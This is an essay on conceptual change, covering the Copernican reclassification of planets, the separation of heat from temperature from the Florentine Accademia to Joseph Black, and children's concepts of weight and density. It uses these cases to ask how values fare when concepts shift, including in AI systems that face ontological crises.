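# Conceptual change in science and in childhood as a model of what happens to values when concepts change

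## What does it mean for a concept to change, and why does it matter for values?

Conceptual change is the replacement or reworking of the concepts people think with, as distinct from a change in what they believe. Historians and philosophers of science have argued about it since the early 1960s, when Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend claimed that a new theory can alter what scientific words mean. Developmental psychologists later asked whether children go through something similar. Conceptual change also matters for values, because people state their values in terms of concepts. A law against theft relies on a concept of property, and if that concept changes, it is not obvious what happens to the law. Artificial intelligence researchers have encountered the same problem in machines that keep learning while they pursue goals.

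The sun, once classed as a planet, is a well-known case. For Ptolemy, the second-century astronomer whose earth-centred system held for some 1,400 years, a planet was a heavenly body that moved against the background of the fixed stars. Arabatzis and Kindi, in *The Problem of Conceptual Change in the Philosophy and History of Science*, list seven of them: the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. For Copernicus, who published his sun-centred system in 1543, a planet was a body that moved around the sun. This definition removed the sun and the moon from the list and added the earth, leaving six planets.

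The sun was reclassified as a star after Copernicus, though people often credit him with the change. His followers, including Kepler, took the sun for the unique central body of the universe and denied that the stars were suns, according to the Vatican Observatory's discussion of Giordano Bruno. Bruno suggested around 1590 that the sun was a star, as Anaxagoras had some two thousand years earlier, but according to the Stanford Solar Center, nobody could prove it until astronomers measured the distances to the stars in the nineteenth century. For a time, then, a careful Copernican would have classed the sun as neither a planet nor a star.

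### Beliefs and concepts

An astronomer who went over from Ptolemy to Copernicus certainly changed some beliefs. Whether he also changed a concept is easier to judge beside a case in which little except belief moved. Kuhn (1962), in *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, tells how astronomers saw a star on at least seventeen occasions between 1690 and 1781 in positions where Uranus must have been. In 1781 William Herschel, with a better telescope, took the same object for a comet, and some months later Anders Lexell proposed that its orbit was that of a planet. Astronomers already had a test for being a planet, an orbit of the right kind around the sun, and they learned that one more body passed it. (Kuhn himself called the episode a minor paradigm change and thought that it affected what astronomers were able to see, so the example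 is not as clean as one would like.)

Copernicus changed the test for being a planet. When a follower of Ptolemy called the sun a planet, he meant that it moves against the fixed stars, and a Copernican can agree that it does as seen from the earth. *The Road Since Structure* (Kuhn, 1990) treats the difference between "planets travel around the earth" and "planets travel around the sun" as more than one of fact, because the two kinds called "planet" share some members but each has members the other lacks.

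A concept, roughly as the developmental psychologist Susan Carey uses the word, is a mental representation that a person uses to sort and reason about things. Philosophers in the tradition of Wittgenstein instead think of having a concept as an ability, chiefly the ability to use a word properly. The extension of a concept is the set of things it covers, so the extension of Ptolemy's "planet" is the seven bodies he counted as planets. Reference is what a word or concept picks out in the world, as distinct from what its users believe about it. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, and did so even for people who thought they were two bodies. An ontology is the set of kinds, properties and relations that a person, theory or system uses to describe the world. In an ontology shift, one such set replaces another, so that the old concepts no longer match the new ones one to one.

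These distinctions affect how to read an astronomer's own testimony. Kuhn remarked in 1962 that a convert to Copernicus says he mistakenly took the moon for a planet, not that the moon used to be a planet and is now a satellite. If "planet" had always referred to bodies that circle the sun, the convert is right and has corrected an error. If it had referred to whatever wanders among the stars, he made no error and has taken up a new concept under an old word. Since the testimony fits both readings, Kuhn looked for indirect evidence in what astronomers did. For instance, Western astronomers first recorded changes in the supposedly immutable heavens in the half-century after Copernicus proposed his system. That evidence is suggestive, but a change of expectation would explain it about as well as a change of concept.

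Dudley Shapere complained in 1964 that Kuhn had offered no way of deciding when a meaning has changed, and Hilary Putnam asked whether every change to a theory changes the meaning of all its words. Arabatzis and Kindi report Feyerabend's answer that a word's meaning changes when the new theory implies that nothing falls under the old concepts, or when it rearranges the classes into which scientists sort things. "Force" would therefore keep its meaning if physicists revised only the strength of gravity, and the meaning of "planet" changed with Copernicus but not with Herschel. Shapere objected that scientists often choose their classes for convenience, and could choose them so that no new theory ever rearranged them.

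The objection has some force, and Carey does not insist on a sharp line. In *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (1988), she assumes a continuum of degrees of conceptual difference. In *Knowledge Enrichment and Conceptual Change in Folkbiology* (1998), Johnson and Carey allow for various intermediate cases between adding knowledge and changing concepts. They also think conceptual change takes years in a single person and sometimes centuries in a science.

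### Kinds of conceptual change

Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, think that differentiation is probably the most common kind of conceptual change. In differentiation, one concept splits into two or more that the old theory did not distinguish. Their example is Galileo's distinction between average and instantaneous velocity. Average velocity is distance covered divided by time taken, Δx/Δt. Instantaneous velocity is the velocity at a single moment, which is the value that ratio approaches as Δt shrinks towards zero. Suppose one of two runners sprints at the start, tires and loses. The loser was faster at the tenth second, but the winner was faster over the whole race. Someone with only one concept, "faster", can end up saying that each runner was faster than the other. Smith and her colleagues adopt Kuhn's view that such a concept is not vague or muddled in itself,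 and that it causes no problems until people apply it to situations like this one.

A new distinction does not always mean a new concept. Carey mentions a two-year-old who cannot tell collies from poodles. When the child learns to, the concept "dog" may keep the same role in the child's thinking, with some breeds added beneath it. In the stronger kind of differentiation, the parent concept is no longer used. Physics after Galileo, for example, has no law that uses a concept of speed that blurs average and instantaneous speed.

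People who have two concepts can also write as though they had only one. This happens when they falsely believe that two quantities always rise and fall together, and so use one as a stand-in for the other. To tell whether people have one concept or two, Carey examines the role the concepts play in the theory. People have two concepts if they use the quantities in separate explanations or state laws that relate one to the other. Historians have applied this test most closely to heat and temperature, which scientists before the eighteenth century did not distinguish.

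Coalescence, the reverse of differentiation, happens when a single concept replaces two that people had considered distinct. Aristotle distinguished natural motion, such as a heavy body falling towards its place of rest, from artificial motion, such as a stone thrown by hand. On this view, a stone swinging on a chain is falling with difficulty. Galileo dropped the distinction and used one concept of motion.

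Newton changed the concept of weight in another way, by reanalyzing a property as a relation. Before Newton, weight was understood as a property of the stone itself, like its shape. After him, it was understood as a pull between the stone and another body, normally the earth, so a stone's weight depends on where it is. The same stone weighs about a sixth as much on the moon as on the earth.

Scientists also abandon concepts outright. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a "principle" that they thought substances gave off when they burned. Modern chemists hold that burning consumes oxygen and that nothing fits the definition of phlogiston. But modern readers can still make sense of some of the old descriptions. From Joseph Priestley's description of how to produce "dephlogisticated air", they can tell that he was producing oxygen, or air with extra oxygen in it. Carey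 takes this point from the philosopher Philip Kitcher.

Most episodes of conceptual change involve more than one kind. Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, adds that people may place familiar things in newly created categories, as when the sun came to be classed as a star and the earth as a planet, and that a property once central to a concept may become incidental. For example, a child who comes to understand reproduction no longer thinks that being small and helpless is what makes something a baby.

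### Values in an old vocabulary

Some concepts are value-laden, meaning that applying them normally expresses approval or disapproval. Calling a statement a lie normally counts against the speaker, and calling an effect a harm counts against whatever caused it. (Philosophers call value-laden concepts with substantial descriptive content, such as "cruel", thick, and ones such as "good" thin.) Other concepts are neutral and become part of a value only when someone uses them to state a rule or a goal. "Weight" is neutral, but there have long been laws requiring traders to use honest weights. In both cases, what the value covers depends on what the concept covers.

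Suppose a village forbids driving fast at a time when nobody there distinguishes average from instantaneous velocity. A driver takes ten minutes to get through, which is a reasonable time, but she spends most of it stopped and the rest at racing speed. Whether she broke the rule depends on whether the villagers restate it in terms of average velocity, instantaneous velocity or both, and the old wording doesn't determine which. They would probably ask what the rule was for, remember the children who cross the road, and choose instantaneous velocity. This is a sensible repair, but it relies on a second value, the children's safety, whose concepts have not changed.

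Phlogiston presents harder cases. If a physician recommended dephlogisticated air to patients with weak lungs, we can keep his advice and replace the old name with "oxygen", because people could identify the gas without the theory. If a physician warned his patients against phlogiston, his warning has no clear replacement. It may become a warning against smoke or stale air, or it may have to be dropped.

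People can also share a value but differ over the concept it depends on. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) cite the finding from developmental psychology that a young child who watches an adult pour the same amount of liquid into a short wide glass and a tall thin one will believe the tall one holds more. The child and the adult may both want equal shares of juice and still disagree about who got less. Rane and colleagues attribute this to the child's lack of the concept of volume, although one could also describe it as a false belief about tall glasses, and the disagreement would be the same. They conclude that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to give the systems human values. That order may be too strict, because speakers whose concepts differ in one area usually agree about much else, which is why historians can still understand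 Priestley.

Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the general problem the name "ontological crisis". *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each state of the world as the agent's ontology describes it. If the agent upgrades or replaces that ontology, its original goal may not be well defined in the new one. The agent has to resolve this crisis before it can make plans towards its goals.

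De Blanc's example is a machine that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. The machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. This case is easier than it looks, because physicists already have a definition of temperature that works in quantum theory, and the machine would only have to find it. Nobody has such a definition ready for "prevent harm". De Blanc sketched a mathematical method for translating a goal from one model of the world to another. He also noted that human beings go through ontological crises, and he urged researchers to find out how people reinterpret their values when this happens. Much of the evidence on that question comes from the history of science and the psychology of childhood.

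### How a neural network learns

De Blanc's agent has a utility function that someone could write down and inspect. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI systems, usually has nothing so explicit. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies one more simple step, such as replacing a negative sum with zero, before passing the result on.

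The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. A separate training procedure feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error. It then changes each weight w to w − η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error grows with that weight, and η is a small step size. Over many repetitions, the error falls. A language model, a network that produces text, learns this way to predict the next piece of a text from what came before.

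Such a network encodes "wolf" as a representation, which is a pattern of internal activity, and not as a definition that someone supplied. If a layer has a thousand units, its response to a photograph is a list of a thousand numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in this space, or a single unit, that responds to an identifiable property of the input, such as fur. That property may not be the one people had in mind. Rane and colleagues mention a system that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. On snowy photographs of wolves, its answers would have looked like those of someone who knew what a wolf is. They also warn that a network may not use its representations as people would, even when those representations relate to one another much as human concepts do, with "man" placed relative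 to "king" as "woman" is to "queen".

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on new data. Developers use it to fit a general model to a specific task, or to change which requests the model will comply with. It adjusts the weights that earlier training produced, so training on one thing can disturb how the network represents another. It also doesn't keep separate weights for what a concept covers and for whether the network treats those cases as good or bad.

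To be useful here, an account of conceptual change has to predict which cases the changed concept covers and which of those cases keep the old approval or disapproval. The first can change without the second. Ancient astrologers assigned a day of the week to each of the seven planets. Copernicus took the sun and the moon out of that class and put the earth into it, yet Sunday and Monday kept their names and the earth never received a day. This example proves little, because a calendar is more a habit than a value, but the same two questions arise for a network that developers have trained to refuse requests involving harm. If later training on medical texts splits its representation of harm in two, we would want to know which requests fall under each half and which of those the network still refuses.

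## How did heat and temperature become two concepts?

A cup of boiling water is hotter than a warm bath, but the bath gives off far more heat as it cools because it holds much more water. Temperature is how hot a thing is. Heat, as physicists now use the word, is energy that passes from a hotter thing to a colder one. Seventeenth-century scientists used thermometers constantly, yet according to Carey and her fellow psychologist Marianne Wiser, they had one concept where we have two. Wiser and Carey's *When Heat and Temperature Were One* (1983) traces the split from a Florentine academy that began work in 1657 to the Scottish chemist Joseph Black, a century later. In *Concept Innateness Concept Continuity and Bootstrapping*, Carey (2011) lists the split among the case studies around which she organized her book *The Origin of Concepts*.

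### The thermometers of Florence

The Accademia del Cimento (roughly, the academy of experiment) met until 1667 under the patronage of Prince Leopoldo de' Medici. Its diaries list more than six hundred sessions. It published only a tiny portion of this research, according to Museo Galileo's page on the 1667 book *Saggi di naturali esperienze*. The members had fine thermometers. The University of Oxford's *Instruments* describes some as about a metre tall, with hundreds of degrees marked along the glass, a black button for each degree and a white one for every tenth.

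Much of what the Academicians wanted to explain was freezing. Water expands when it turns to ice, which was awkward for anyone who held that cold is only the absence of heat. Followers of the French philosopher Pierre Gassendi said that atoms of cold push into the water, swell it and weld its particles together. Giannini (2023), in *Capturing, Modeling, Overseeing, and Making Credible*, describes how Leopoldo tried to make the answer visible. He chilled an empty flask with a long neck, turned it upside down in a bowl of water and broke the neck, and the water went in freely. When he did the same with a heated flask, no water entered, and something like a waft came out of the mouth. Heat therefore seemed to be a body, and cold the lack of one. (A physicist today would say that he saw warm air leaving.)

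The Academicians also studied freezing. They poured water into a glass bulb with a long thin neck, stood it in crushed ice with a thermometer, and watched the water level in the neck. The level jumped when the bulb went into the ice, sank slowly, stopped, crept up again, and shot up at the moment of freezing, when the bulb burst. They repeated this with other liquids and drew up tables of the level and the thermometer reading at each stage, timing the changes with a pendulum.

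The first jump started a quarrel. Giovanni Alfonso Borelli thought that the cold shrank the glass and so forced the liquid up. To disprove this, Carlo Rinaldini proposed heating a metal ring that fitted exactly on a plug. He expected the ring to swell inwards and grip harder, but it came loose. Rinaldini suggested that the heat had thinned the air between ring and plug, and Vincenzo Viviani sent him a geometrical proof that a ring cannot grow in proportion unless its hole grows too. In Giannini's account, they argued about sizes and did not consider how much heat the ring had taken in.

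The Academicians came closer to measuring heat itself in experiments of 1667 that they left out of the *Saggi*. Fenby (1987), in *Heat*, knows of no earlier experiments of this kind. To find "the degree of heat that keeps tin melted", they put molten tin into water and measured how much the water warmed. The rise depends on how hot the tin is, but also on the amounts of tin and water. Twice as much tin at the same temperature would have warmed the water nearly twice as much. They also noticed that a thermometer in sunlight soon settles at a steady reading, and explained that it was getting as much heat as it was losing.

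### One concept or two

These experiments involve pieces of both modern concepts. The Academicians held that heat causes boiling, which we still attribute to heat, but they also used "heat" to mean the hotness one feels, which belongs with temperature. Smith and colleagues, summarizing the 1983 study, raise the objection that if the pieces were distinct, one could say the Academicians had two concepts all along and later scientists learned more about each. Wiser and Carey, following Kuhn, answer that what counts is the role of the pieces in the theory.

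Smith and colleagues describe that role for an undifferentiated concept, one that unites components a later theory assigns to different concepts. People who have such a concept never apply its components separately and systematically. In some contexts they apply both to the same phenomenon at once, in a way that later looks like confusion. They don't relate either component on its own to other concepts, and they have no explicit belief about how the two are related. Someone who lacks a concept altogether doesn't apply any of its components in any context.

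The tin experiment looks like a confusion of this kind, since the question is about a degree and the measurement depends on an amount. But it isn't decisive, because a modern physicist whose thermometer couldn't survive molten tin might also weigh everything and calculate the temperature. The thermometer in the sun is harder for Wiser and Carey to account for, because explaining a steady reading by equal flows of heat in and out sounds like a law that connects heat with temperature. But a person with one concept could give the same explanation if he thought the reading showed how much heat was in the thermometer, as the level in a cistern shows how much water is in it.

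The old concept could also serve its users well. Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder described the child's first idea of quantity as a diffuse whole in which weight and volume are fused. But Kuhn, as with "faster", saw nothing muddled in scientists' undivided concepts, and heating water shows why. The longer a pan of water stands over a steady fire, the more heat it has received and the hotter it is, so "more heat" is true in both senses and predictions that use it come out right. It can be true in one sense and false in the other only when people compare different amounts or different materials, or when something melts, freezes or boils. The Academicians spent a lot of time watching water freeze, but they were chiefly interested in its volume.

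The test also assumes that the Academicians shared a theory, but historians have given reasons to doubt this. Boschiero (2007) devotes a chapter of *Experiment and natural philosophy in seventeenth-century Tuscany* to the freezing experiments. He argues that the members were constructing experiments they could interpret in favour of views they already held, more than following an experimental method. They were split on heat and cold, with two Aristotelians on one side and mechanists, including Leopoldo, on the other. Giannini likewise finds two coexisting ideas in the academy, heat as a quality and heat as a body.

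So it is misleading to speak of "the" Florentine theory of heat. The claim that the Florentines did not distinguish heat's amount from its strength is less affected, because the camps could disagree about what heat is without making that distinction. Still, someone who believes in fiery particles could easily ask how many there are and how closely they are packed. If the atomists never asked, they may have been too busy with the quarrel over cold. In that case, the missing distinction reflects their interests more than the limits of their thinking.

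### Black's two discoveries

In the 1720s Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit mixed water and mercury at different temperatures, at the suggestion of the Dutch physician Herman Boerhaave. Joseph Black, who studied heat at the University of Glasgow between 1756 and 1766, explained the result with an example in round numbers. If you mix water at 100 degrees with an equal volume of water at 150, you get water at 125. If you replace the warmer water with mercury at 150, the mixture reaches only 120. The mercury has lost 30 degrees and the water has gained only 20, yet all the heat that left the mercury entered the water. Mercury therefore needs only two-thirds as much heat as an equal volume of water to warm by one degree.

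Black called the heat a body needs to warm by a given amount its capacity for heat. The specific heat of a substance, c, is the heat one gram needs to warm by one degree, so warming m grams by ΔT degrees takes a quantity of heat Q = m·c·ΔT. Heat and temperature are different quantities, and this law connects them.

Mercury is more than 13 times as dense as water, and the accepted view was that it should warm and cool that much more slowly. The Scottish doctor George Martine had already found that it does both about twice as fast as an equal volume of water. (Modern tables give mercury a little under half the capacity of the same volume of water, so Martine came closer than Fahrenheit.)

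Objects in an unheated room all reach the same thermometer reading. From this, Boerhaave and his fellow Dutchman Pieter van Musschenbroek inferred that heat spreads equally through space, so that a cubic foot of gold holds as much heat as a cubic foot of feathers. Black complained that they had confused the quantity of heat with its intensity. He may have been unfair by the test that Smith and colleagues propose, because Boerhaave and Musschenbroek had an explicit belief about how the quantity of heat in a body depends on its thermometer reading and its volume. Although the belief was false, a person needs separate concepts of heat and temperature to hold it.

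Others were also distinguishing heat from temperature in practice. Brook Taylor, an English mathematician, was one of several who checked thermometers by mixing equal volumes of hot and cold water and seeing whether the reading fell halfway between. Anyone who asks whether equal rises of the mercury mean equal additions of heat has already distinguished the two. Smith and colleagues credit Black with the distinction because his work passes their test. Black probably deserves most of the credit, but the split seems to have begun before him.

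Latent heat made the distinction much harder to miss. Most people who had considered the matter thought that ice at its melting point needed only a little more heat to melt completely. Black replied that a thaw would then melt all the snow within minutes and cause terrible floods, whereas snow and ice can take weeks to melt. He also considered an experiment in which Fahrenheit had cooled water several degrees below freezing while it stayed liquid. When Fahrenheit shook the vessel, some of the water froze at once and the thermometer rose to 32 °F. Black concluded that water gives up heat when it freezes and takes in the same heat when it melts. He called this heat latent because a thermometer does not show it.

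Black and his students measured the heat absorbed by melting ice in 1761. They hung equal masses of ice and ice-cold water in a warm room. If the water warmed by 14 °F an hour and the ice took ten hours to melt, the ice had absorbed enough heat to warm the same mass of water by 140 °F. This method needs little more than a thermometer and a clock, and the Academicians had both. Black then checked the figure by mixing equal masses of ice and boiling water, which gave him water at 50 °F. The boiling water had cooled by 162 degrees and the melted ice had warmed by only 18, so melting had used up the other 144. Fenby converts the average of Black's values to 5.9 kilojoules per mole, compared with a modern value of 6.0.

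Suppose we put 100 g of ice at 0 °C into 100 g of water at 80 °C. Cooling one gram of water by one degree releases about 4.18 joules, so the water gives up 100 × 4.18 × 80 = 33,440 joules as it cools to 0 °C. Melting one gram of ice takes about 334 joules, so melting all of it takes 33,400. The two amounts almost cancel, leaving 200 g of water at about 0 °C. If we had started with 100 g of ice-cold water instead of ice, the mixture would have come to 40 °C. Black did this experiment with water at 176 °F (80 °C) and got water that was just ready to freeze. A person with only one concept for heat and temperature has to say that the ice took in a great deal of heat and became no hotter, which is close to a contradiction in that person's terms.

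Black was inclined to think that heat was a substance. Henry Cavendish, who worked out specific and latent heats independently at about the same time, thought it was the motion of particles. Both men distinguished heat from temperature, so the distinction could be made without settling what heat is. But they had to assume that heat is neither created nor destroyed as it passes between bodies, because otherwise they could not have inferred how much heat the water gained from how much the mercury lost.

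Much of the old way of talking still works after the split. "The kettle is hotter than the cistern" becomes a statement about temperature, and "the fire gives heat to the pot" a statement about heat. Smith and colleagues think we can trace the new concepts back to the old one because the two theories agree on some of the data and some components keep their roles. For other sentences, as with the village's speed rule, someone has to decide which new concept applies. A landlord who had promised "the same heat" to two lodgers with rooms of different sizes might owe them the same temperature or the same amount of fuel.

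### Temperature before and after Black

The invention of the thermometer seems to have changed the concept of temperature little. In Latin, *temperatura* could mean a proper mixture, and Pliny used it for the right blend of metals in a bronze statue. For more than a century after the first thermometers, people read degrees of heat and cold from them but still used "temperature" for a thing's general condition. Fahrenheit's mercury thermometers, on sale from 1717, mattered more because they were reliable. But in the 1750s the *Pennsylvania Gazette* still wrote that the liquor in a thermometer had risen thirty degrees, and it didn't use "temperature" in something like our sense until the 1780s. Benjamin Franklin used the word in the old way in 1765, while Thomas Jefferson, who was much younger, used it in the new one.

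These facts support Wiser and Carey's account, because they show that people can read an instrument for generations without having the concept we think it measures. They also make it harder to treat the parent concept as two ready-made concepts joined together. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, argues that temperature was at first a qualitative concept. A thermoscope shows only that one thing is hotter than another, while a thermometer shows by how much, and Sherry thinks Black's work made it possible to tell the two instruments apart. If he is right, the Academicians could rank things by hotness, but their degrees did not yet measure differences in it, and Black helped to create the concept of temperature as well as to separate it from heat.

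Scientists went on revising both concepts after Black. In the nineteenth century William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked to turn the degree into a true unit of measure, and by the end of the century physicists had several overlapping definitions of temperature. Black thought of heat as something a body contains, which Fenby compares to energy. Physicists now distinguish the energy in a body from heat, which is energy moving from one body to another. They also gave up the rule that heat is always conserved, since rubbing two cold things together warms them both. Smith and colleagues would expect such revisions, because on Kuhn's view the concepts that result from a split may themselves combine things that scientists later have to separate.

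## Do children's concepts divide in the same way?

Historians can use the Florentine Academicians' diaries and book to argue about what they meant by "heat", but psychologists have to infer a child's concepts from the child's mistakes. Smith and colleagues did this for weight and density in their 1985 paper. Steel is nearly three times as dense as aluminium, so a steel block weighs nearly three times as much as an aluminium block of the same size. The children only needed the everyday idea that something can be heavy for its size, and didn't have to measure anything or calculate density by dividing mass by volume.

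Of the 78 children, 18 were three years old, 18 were four, 18 were five, 12 were six or seven, and 12 were eight or nine. Most came from a private day school in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### Three explanations for one mistake

Piaget and Inhelder described children who thought that popcorn gets heavier when it pops, because it gets bigger. Other children expected a ball of wax and a ball of clay to weigh the same if they were the same size. Smith and colleagues point out that at least three states of mind would produce these answers. The child may have no concept of weight and be answering about size. She may have a single undifferentiated concept of size and weight. Or she may have distinct concepts of size and weight but falsely believe that the two always go together.

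The sign of an undifferentiated concept is that the child mixes up its parts, as the Florentines did. A child who lacks a concept ignores it even when an experimenter draws attention to it. A child who has separate concepts of size and weight but a false belief about how they are related keeps them apart in simple tasks and goes wrong only when she has to work out one from the other. One task can't separate these possibilities, so Smith and colleagues gave every child a series of tasks.

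The difference matters for rules as well as for physics. Suppose a teacher forbids throwing heavy toys, and a child wonders about a steel marble, which weighs little but is heavy for its size. If she has no concept of density, the marble is plainly allowed, and a later ban on dense toys would be a new rule. If her concept of weight includes being heavy for one's size, the old rule doesn't settle whether she may throw the marble. A child who has the same concept of weight as the teacher, but thinks that big things are always heavy, will wrongly put away a large foam ball, but can correct herself just by picking it up.

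### Size and weight

To test for a fused concept of size and weight, Smith and colleagues asked the children which cubes would fit into a box and touch a penny at the bottom, and which would make a foam-rubber bridge collapse and squash the toy alligator under it. Some cubes were small and heavy, such as a steel one weighing 440 grams, or large and light, such as a Styrofoam one weighing 42. Smith and colleagues call these critical items, because a child who confuses size with weight will tend to get them wrong while getting the other cubes right. The children also held pairs of cylinders and said whether one was larger, or heavier, than the other.

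In 624 answers about the box, the children made 11 mistakes. They made more mistakes about the bridge, but they did slightly better on the critical cubes (10% wrong) than on the others (14%). When they compared the weights of two cylinders by hand, 89% of their errors were calling two different weights the same, which looks more like trouble telling weights apart than like confusing weight with size. No child mixed up size and weight in all four tasks. Even the three-year-olds seem to have had separate concepts of size and weight.

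The same children still made Piaget and Inhelder's mistake. Shown a piece of steel and asked to choose which of three aluminium pieces weighed the same, without lifting anything, children up to the age of seven chose the one of the same size much more often than the one time in three expected from guessing. But earlier in the session, when they saw a small piece of steel beside a large piece of aluminium and could lift them, 62% wanted to do so before answering. Most of the rest guessed from the material. A child who thought that weight was strictly proportional to size would have had no reason to lift anything. These children apparently treated size as a rough guide to weight, which they used when they had no better one.

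### Weight and density

For density, Smith and colleagues began with a lesson in which children handled same-sized pieces of steel and aluminium, some covered in yellow paper, and practised sorting them into a steel "family" and an aluminium "family". The children then sorted ten new covered blocks one at a time. Four were critical items, the two smallest steel blocks and the two largest aluminium ones. The smallest steel block weighed 72 grams and the largest aluminium block 300. A child who sorted by weight alone would put at least two of the four in the wrong family, wherever she drew the line between heavy and light. To sort all four correctly, she had to notice that the largest aluminium block was about twelve times the size of the smallest steel one but only about four times as heavy.

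The next task was a forced choice. The experimenter handed the child one of the small steel blocks and one of the large aluminium blocks together, said that one was steel and the other aluminium, and asked which was steel.

The verbal task used pairs of bare brass, aluminium and wood cylinders, so the children could see what they were holding. For each pair, children had to say whether one cylinder was "made of a heavier kind of stuff" or both were made of the same kind. In the critical pairs, the heavier cylinder was not made of the denser material. Some of these pairs were a large and a small cylinder of the same material.

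The table gives the percentage of children in each age group whose answers followed weight alone, density alone or a mixture of the two. (On the sorting task, the answers of 22% of the three-year-olds and 6% of the four-year-olds fitted none of these patterns.)

| Age | Sorting: weight | Sorting: mixed | Sorting: density | Forced choice: density | Verbal: density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 17 |
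| 4 | 61 | 33 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 28 | 50 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 0 | 58 | 42 | 33 | 33 |
| 8–9 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 33 | 75 |

Mixed answers on the sorting task rose from 33% at age four to 58% at six to seven, and then fell. On the verbal task, three-quarters of the eight- and nine-year-olds answered purely by density, and none of the five-year-olds did. Individual percentages are weak evidence, because one child in a group of 12 accounts for 8 percentage points. The return of weight-only sorting among the oldest group reflects the answers of three children.

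When Smith and colleagues combined each child's results from three density tasks, half of the three- and four-year-olds gave no sign of using "heavy for its size". Fifteen of the 18 five-year-olds and nine of the 12 six- and seven-year-olds sometimes used it and sometimes used plain weight, without realizing when each was called for. Eight of the 12 oldest children kept the two apart. Smith and colleagues infer that children start with a concept of weight based on how heavy a thing feels, later add "heavy for its size" as another way of being heavy, and only then separate weight from density. This reverses the usual order in developmental theories, in which the fused concept comes first.

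Children can mix density into their idea of weight without noticing because, as Smith and colleagues explain, calling something heavy always involves a comparison. A telephone can be heavy for a telephone, and a suitcase can be heavy for a child but not for an adult. "Heavy for its size" looks like one more comparison of this kind until the child has a reason to treat it as a property of the material.

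The claim that density is "totally absent" from the concepts of three- and four-year-olds is stronger than the evidence, since the other half of them showed the mixed pattern on at least some tasks. A fused concept should also produce errors in the opposite direction, with density affecting judgments of weight. Only eleven children made such errors. Some of them, for instance, called a small dense cylinder heavier than a large one that weighed more. Eight of the eleven also appeared undifferentiated in the density tasks, and seven of those eight had done a density task earlier in the same session. Smith and colleagues would expect this pattern if the density task had brought that part of the concept to mind, but the pattern comes from only a few children.

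### Why were the same blocks harder in pairs?

At every age, children made nearly twice as many errors on the four critical blocks in the forced choice as in sorting. Since the blocks were identical, the children's concepts alone cannot explain the difference. Smith and colleagues suggested that holding one block in each hand draws attention to the difference in weight. They also suspected that sorting allowed a shortcut. A child who had recently held a small aluminium block could notice that a small steel one was about the same size but much heavier. In the forced choice, she had to make the harder judgement of whether the bigger block was heavier by enough.

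They checked this by looking at the order in which each child had received the blocks. When children with mixed answers sorted a critical block correctly, a block of similar size but the other metal had come 1.8 places earlier on average. When they sorted it incorrectly, that block had come 3.1 places earlier. For children who sorted by weight alone, the averages were nearly the same, at 2.4 and 2.5. This is good evidence that the mixed answers were not just careless sorting by weight, because a careless child's errors would not depend on which blocks she had just held.

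If the forced choice is hard to work out, some children may have had two concepts but failed to carry out the comparison. Smith and colleagues accept this for the oldest group, the eight- and nine-year-olds, 75% of whom answered by density on the verbal task but only 33% in the forced choice. They don't accept it for the younger children, who did no better on the verbal task. In that task the materials were visible, and the children had just learned that a piece of brass is heavier than a piece of aluminium of the same size, so a child who understood density but found it hard to judge by feel should have done better than in the forced choice. This argument is fairly strong, but it assumes that a five-year-old who understands density would see that the brass demonstration applies to pieces of different sizes.

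### Does the task decide what a child knows?

Kloos, Fisher and Van Orden went further in *Situated Naïve Physics* (2010). They argue that a child's performance on a density task reflects the relation between the task and the child's history, so there is no point in asking which task measures what the child really knows. On their account, most of the tasks that young children fail draw attention to weight and size.

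Their example of a task that draws attention to density comes from Amy Kohn, who reported in 1993 that four- and five-year-olds could tell better than chance whether blocks would float. Kloos and colleagues made ten cubes that varied in weight and volume in many small steps but had only two densities, twice and half that of water. They asked people whether each cube would sink or float, without ever putting one in water. They showed the cubes sometimes one at a time and sometimes in pairs in which the floater weighed at least as much as the sinker.

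For the six cubes that appeared in both conditions, people answered correctly 75% of the time when the cubes were shown singly and 66% when they were shown in pairs. The difference was reliable for adults and for children of six and over, but not for younger children. Kloos and colleagues had always shown the pairs first. In a second experiment, 20 new children saw only single cubes. The four- and five-year-olds got about 70% right, while the two- and three-year-olds were still guessing.

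The success of the four- and five-year-olds doesn't establish that they were responding to density. The five sinkers weighed between 77 and 503 grams and the five floaters between 30 and 197, so a child who said that everything over 100 grams sinks would be right about seven of the ten cubes. Other cut-offs between 48 and 314 grams give the same score. Kloos and colleagues also reported results for the six cubes that weighed 77, 123 or 197 grams, with one sinker and one floater at each weight. Weight doesn't help with these, and the children still got 69% right over the whole session. But all the sinkers in this set are smaller than all the floaters, so a child who thought that small cubes sink and large ones float would make no mistakes. Neither rule alone explains both results, but a group of ten in which some children went by weight and others by size would come close.

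Kloos and colleagues also wanted to rule out the possibility that judging two objects at once is simply harder, so they gave 25 children aged four and five only pairs. The children got 72% of the pairs right when the heavier cube was also the denser one, and 46% when weight was uninformative or misleading. They did worst, at 28%, when the floater was 120 grams heavier than the sinker. *Will It Float?* (Kloos, 2008) had found a smaller difference of the same kind, 82% against 71%, in ten children.

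So children can answer questions about two cubes at a time. But Kloos and colleagues acknowledge that children could get the easier pairs right by weight alone. Those pairs don't require working out whether an object is heavy enough for its size, which is the demand Smith and colleagues had in mind.

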